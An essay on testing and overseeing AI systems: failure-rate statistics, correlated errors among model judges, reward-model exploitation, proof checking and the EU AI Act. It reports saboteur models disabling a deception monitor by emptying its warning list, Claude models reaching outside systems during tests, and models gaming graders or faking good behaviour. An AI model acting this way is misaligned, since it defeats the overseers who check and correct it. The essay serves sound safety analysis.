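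Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but those examples were hard to find among thousands of others. The innocent models also misbehaved often enough that their average scores were close to those of the other two saboteurs. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated scores would have been enough if the innocent models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. They had not trained any of the saboteurs to hide, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do.

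### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

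With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a system would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To show that a system fails no more than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Those trials must also be independent. Asking one question 3,000 times mostly measures how consistently a model answers that question. Near-copies of a question add more information, but less than unrelated questions. Among the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, failures on the four questions in a family had correlations between 0.09 and 0.20. At 0.20, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.6. The 3,000 questions would then count as about 1,875 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 0.16%.

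Even a valid limit covers only the kind of input that the testers used. At the upper end of Wu's estimate, large, endangered rings would appear in 0.1% of KataGo's games. A sample of 3,000 games would then contain about three on average, and there would be a 5% chance that it contained none. KataGo could lose every game with such a ring and still have an excellent record. That record would put no limit on how often an opponent trained to build rings could win.

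The same arithmetic applies to methods for finding failures. After Claude models reached real organisations' systems in four security tests, Anthropic scanned old transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But a method that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The four also had similar causes and came from tests built by one company, so finding them doesn't show that this method would detect a different kind of incident.

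### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate the risk of failures that are unlikely to appear in a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has its own probability *p* of producing a given behaviour. A query that seems harmless after one attempt might produce the behaviour once in a thousand attempts. By estimating these probabilities, developers can learn about the risk even if the behaviour never appears in a test.

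The method extrapolates from the ten test queries with the highest probabilities. It gives each one a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has a 0.67% probability of causing a failure and the tenth riskiest has a 0.0045% probability. Then −ln *p* is about 10 for the tenth riskiest query (the top 1%) and about 5 for the riskiest (the top 0.1%). It should halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries. Among 10,000 queries, the riskiest would have −ln *p* = 2.5, or a probability of about 8%. Among 100,000, the probability would be about 29%. A developer who saw no failures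 in the test would still have good reason to expect some in use.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested Claude models that are now old on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead developers to release an unsafe model.

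The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in a more open-ended task.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment will come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model, so forecasting addresses the small size of tests but not distribution shift. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

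### When people cannot recognise the failure

In several of these cases, a machine found the failure and people recognised that it was absurd. The opponent trained against KataGo learned only which moves led to wins, but it took a Go player to see how easily KataGo could have saved its ring. Without that judgement, KataGo's defeats might have looked like ordinary losses to a stronger program.

Recognising an absurd mistake can take some care, because a model's odd answer may be the fault of the question. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 question families for flaws such as ambiguous wording, even after all 251 had passed the test on human volunteers.

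The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because they include only failures that somebody has recognised. A system may make other mistakes that look sensible to everyone who checks them, and a list of known cases can't show how common those are.

When people cannot judge an answer directly, they can still detect some mistakes by checking whether the answer breaks a known rule. A consistency check can reveal a contradiction in the evaluation of a chess position that no grandmaster understands, and checking a model's output against physical laws can reveal an impossible storm. These methods miss mistakes that break no known rule.

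People can check a weather forecast by waiting for the outcome, but waiting can come too late for an action that does immediate damage. Another model can check the answer, although it may make the same mistake. A blind audit can measure how well these methods perform, since the organisers know which faults they planted. But they can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and someone still has to judge whether the investigators' findings match the planted faults.

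Human judgement worked in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues because some of the sabotage was obvious once the researcher read the right transcript. One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI models for deception. It stopped the crashes by emptying the program's list of warning signs, so the monitor could no longer detect anything. A saboteur that only made an experiment slightly less informative would have been much harder to distinguish from an honest researcher with a poor idea.

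## Oversight and security for systems with unfamiliar errors

Organisations already have many ways of catching mistakes. Copy editors check writers' work, appeal courts review lower courts' decisions, and bookkeepers enter every transaction twice. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* points out that hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Many such routines depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes. The table lists five of them and uses earlier cases to show how each can fail on a learned system.

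| Safeguard | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | One error points to others nearby | A model often fails one of four near-identical questions and passes the other three |
| Checking only the hard parts | Someone who can do the hard parts can do the easy ones | Models that rarely miss a logic puzzle miscount objects in a clear picture |
| Second opinion | Another expert would make different mistakes | Fifteen of 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle |
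| Licensing exam | A few correct answers show a wider skill | A model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it |
| Escalation when unsure | People usually notice when they are out of their depth | KataGo stays more than 99% confident until its position is lost |

Random spot checks still measure a model's average error rate, but an inspector who finds one error learns less about where to look for the next.

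Routines that check the result directly should work better on machines than routines that rely on knowing the worker. Surgical teams count their instruments before and after an operation, and if the counts differ, something is wrong, no matter who made the mistake or why. Double-entry bookkeeping is a similar consistency check, since the two sets of entries have to balance.

### Misjudging where a model is reliable

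People who decide what to hand over to a model have usually seen only a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from such answers, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

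For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The researchers trained a small network to predict when people would change their estimate. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the expectations their network predicted with the real answers of eight models. They scored each expectation by

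*y* · *b* + *α* · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the expected chance of a correct answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The constant *α* sets how much wrong answers count. A value of *α* = 1 represents a user who relies on a model when at least 50% confident in it, and *α* = 99 represents one who needs to be 99% confident.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at 50% (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379). It was the most capable model, but its good answers led people to expect success on questions it got wrong. The gap at 99% was small, since the other models scored between 0.381 and 0.392. All eight models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a more capable model can be harder to use safely.

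Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this happens. One model can only do arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with easier single-variable problems too, and may end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first model.

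Average scores can also mislead people. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on unevenly spaced pylons, whose planks sag most where the pylons are far apart. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span at a random point on the walk averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

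Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the long ones. Gans suggests that larger models improve in this way, making fewer errors overall but remaining just as uneven. In the mathematical version, the pylons stand at random points with an average gap of 1/*λ*, and a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/*λ*.

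This argument applies to tests that give equal weight to every gap. If the questions came from users' real tasks, the test would sample long gaps as often as users meet them, and its average would be accurate. But users still could not tell from the average which tasks to avoid. A user who could see the gaps would benefit even from a model too unreliable to use blindly, by giving it only tasks near a pylon. Gans shows that learning the gaps from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

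### More human errors or new ways to correct them

Schneier and Sanders propose two kinds of remedy. One is to build models whose mistakes are more like people's, so that existing routines for catching human error work on them too. Developers already train models on human ratings of their answers, and could penalise baffling mistakes more heavily than understandable ones.

This would work only for mistakes that raters see and recognise. It could also increase the total number of errors, if avoiding the strange ones made a model worse at something else. Hardened image classifiers are a partial precedent. Some of the altered pictures that fool them no longer look like the original object to people either, but these classifiers are less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training KataGo against ring attacks was less encouraging, because the program did not learn a person's general idea of a ring.

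The other remedy is to build new correction systems for the mistakes machines make. For example, a user can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different forms and combine the answers, which is harder to do with people because they soon lose patience.

If a model answers each form of a question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of five answers will be correct 94% of the time. At 20% accuracy, the majority will be correct only 6% of the time. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, so it helps when errors are occasional slips and hurts when the model is usually wrong. The tests on financial questions showed that both kinds of error are common.

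Asking a model to check its own work has a similar weakness. Schneier and Sanders say it helps to an extent, but that models can also invent plausible explanations for absurd answers.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss an error 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they tend to miss the same errors, that rate is higher.

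Let *p* be the chance that each checker misses an error. The covariance of their misses is the chance that both miss minus *p*². Dividing this by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each checker's misses, gives the correlation *ρ*. Rearranging,

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ* · *p* · (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 5% and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.25% + 2.375%, or about 2.6%, about ten times the figure for independent checkers.

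| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

A less accurate second checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. If the first checker misses 5% of errors, adding a second that independently misses 20% lowers the joint miss rate to 1%. The joint miss rate would be higher with a second checker that misses only 5% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

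### How similar models' errors are

Developers often use one language model to check another, in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). One of their datasets contained the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the two models were, the more often they agreed on a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

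Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond what accuracy would produce, and found that it rose with ability. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend, and the cause is still unclear.

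More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *ρ* contains about as much information as

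*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent judges. For the nine models, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so adding any number of similar models would not bring it above 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

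Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model's answer may have been reasonable even when most people disagreed with it. But on a second task with more definite answers, the panel provided only as much information as two independent judges. People did better. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels contain as much information as four to six independent ones, although this treats all the people as interchangeable.

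A test of legal knowledge gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes were not enough to identify which one. Using a different kind of checker doesn't seem to help much either if it also learned from examples. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of decision models, another type of automated judge, were correlated with those of language models.

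Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but may not reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

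Gorbett and colleagues explain that each model's own error rate also matters, and it varied widely between pairs. Under the formula for two checkers, if each misses 5% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. Halving each checker's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces the joint miss rate to 0.9%.

A consistency check can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the check can't distinguish their answers from agreement on the truth. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

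A person may be a more useful second checker than another model, because people and models tend to find different questions hard. This works only when the person can judge the answer and has time to do so.

### Safety methods that fail together

The same reasoning applies to methods for making AI systems safe. Engineers often use several layers of protection so that one still works if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of the layers add no protection.

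Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods by asking whether each would still work under seven difficult conditions. In one, the system learns early in training to fake good behaviour. In another, checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

Researchers judged that three of the cheapest training methods share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings, one on ratings from another AI model, and one on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three adjust a network that has already learned most of its abilities and depend on a person or model that can recognise a good answer.

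Debate and representation engineering seemed largely complementary. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a model that was faking good behaviour, but it would fail if the models colluded. Representation engineering changes a network's internal activity directly, so it doesn't need a judge, but an early habit of deception could defeat it. Two other methods had the fewest shared weaknesses but would be expensive or produce less capable systems.

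Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory, and nobody has measured the correlations. The list also leaves out monitoring and other controls on deployed systems. These controls may fail under different conditions from the training methods, which would make them valuable additions.

### When one learned system grades another

People can't rate every answer a language model gives during training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the language model is likely to learn the reward model's mistakes.

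Suppose a grader gives good solutions 8 out of 10 but gives 9 to wrong solutions written in a certain style. At first, only one answer in a thousand is a wrong solution in that style, so the grader looks excellent on a sample of ordinary answers. But training the main model on these grades makes high-scoring answers more common. Eventually most of the model's answers may be wrong solutions in that style, and the grader, though unchanged, will misjudge nearly all of them. By then, the grader's worst-case performance matters much more than its average-case performance.

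A system can exploit weaknesses in an opponent or grader without intending to deceive. KataGo's adversary found the ring attack by repeating whatever won against a fixed opponent. The essay mentions reward models that gave high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Human graders can also be fooled, as in one experiment where a system trained on human ratings learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

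The risk that a model will learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses is highest when the grader's score directly controls training. A check that developers run once, after training, gives the model much less opportunity to learn the check's weaknesses. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, they may select for a model that fools the check. Training a model to imitate good examples carries less risk because it doesn't reward high scores from a grader, but it tends to produce roughly human ability at best.

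The essay also gives several reasons for optimism:

- Developers can retrain a grader as its mistakes come to light, provided people notice them in time.
- More capable systems are often harder to fool, even though ability alone has not been enough.
- A tool that inspects a model's internal numbers is harder to exploit, because the model has no direct control over them.
- Defenders may eventually win, as they seem to have done in cryptography after decades in which people kept breaking new codes.

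The paper guesses at a 20% chance that the problem will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never will be. Later work on KataGo, in which adaptive attackers kept beating retrained networks, supports part of the worry behind these guesses.

Most newer evidence on graders comes from tests in which the graded model could not train against the grader. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

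Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. These results show that graders share blind spots with the models they grade, but not how often training makes a model exploit those blind spots.

### Checking mathematics by computer

A checker that did not learn from examples is less likely to share a learned system's mistakes. Proof checkers such as Lean are one example. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The part of the checker that enforces the rules is small enough for people to examine closely.

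On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers have to check the proofs in the other roughly 400 papers some other way.

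A proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors because the faulty step would not follow from the one before. The check works regardless of how confident the model was, how difficult the argument is or whether any person can follow it. This makes proof checkers unusually helpful for overseeing a system that is more capable than its overseers.

A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Suppose a company wants to prove that its driving software stops for every school bus, but defines "school bus" so strictly that no real vehicle qualifies. A proof would pass, because a claim about every member of an empty group is automatically true. Someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

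The method also needs a statement exact enough to prove. Theorems and some properties of computer programs can be stated that exactly. But nobody has a formal definition that covers every case of a fair hiring decision, or one that always distinguishes a target in a hacking exercise from a bystander.

### Limiting the damage

Since no checker catches everything, operators can also limit the harm an undetected error can do. Schneier and Sanders recommend using AI to make decisions only where its abilities suit the task, with the possible consequences of its mistakes in mind. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways, which made its service slower. Such a restriction works best when it doesn't rely on the faulty ability. A map is enough to keep a car off freeways, but a rule to avoid construction zones might have failed because Waymo's cars sometimes didn't recognise them.

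Least permission means giving a system only the access its task requires. Without internet access, Claude Mythos 5 could not have reached the software project it attacked. But a system with less access can do less, and a test without the internet is less realistic. Operators can also set permissions wrongly, as in the other Claude tests that were supposed to be offline. Even correctly set permissions don't prevent harmful actions that a system's legitimate access allows.

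Operators can make actions reversible, or hold them until someone approves them. The code that Mythos 5 submitted had no effect on the project because a human maintainer had to accept it first. But approval takes time, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. Some actions, such as hitting a pedestrian or publishing private data, cannot be undone.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a few users first. This limits how many people a fault can affect, but rare faults take a long time to appear. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If 1% of the cars received an update, they would drive 40,000 miles a week, and a situation that arises once in a million miles would take about 25 weeks to appear on average. A longer trial would also delay repairs for everyone else, and attackers can wait for the full release before they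 act.

A defence that keeps learning during use changes while attackers are working against it, unlike the fixed networks that KataGo's adversaries trained against. But every change can introduce new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 update did with school buses, so developers have to keep repeating their tests. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also warns that attackers can influence what the system learns, because they supply some of the examples it learns from.

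Incident reports, such as vehicle recall filings, let other operators learn from a failure. But incidents take time to investigate, and companies have a reason to define them narrowly because filing a report can be embarrassing. Reports also come after the event and cover only failures that somebody noticed.

Companies can pay outsiders to report flaws, and Google is paying for examples of tasks that leading models fail. Someone has to sort through the reports, and it may be unclear what counts as a new flaw. For example, KataGo's developers could have received a separate report for every arrangement of stones that produced a dangerous ring. Rewards also draw attention mainly to systems that outsiders can use and mistakes they can recognise.

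### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these precautions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and biometric identification. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers can use backups to help achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must protect them against adversarial examples and tampering with their training data. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs will distort what it learns.

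The article requires robustness as well as accuracy, so a good average score is not enough. But it sets no numerical threshold for either, and it does not specify how different a backup must be from the main system, even though a backup model that made most of the same mistakes would add little protection.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to conduct adversarial testing, began to apply in August 2025.
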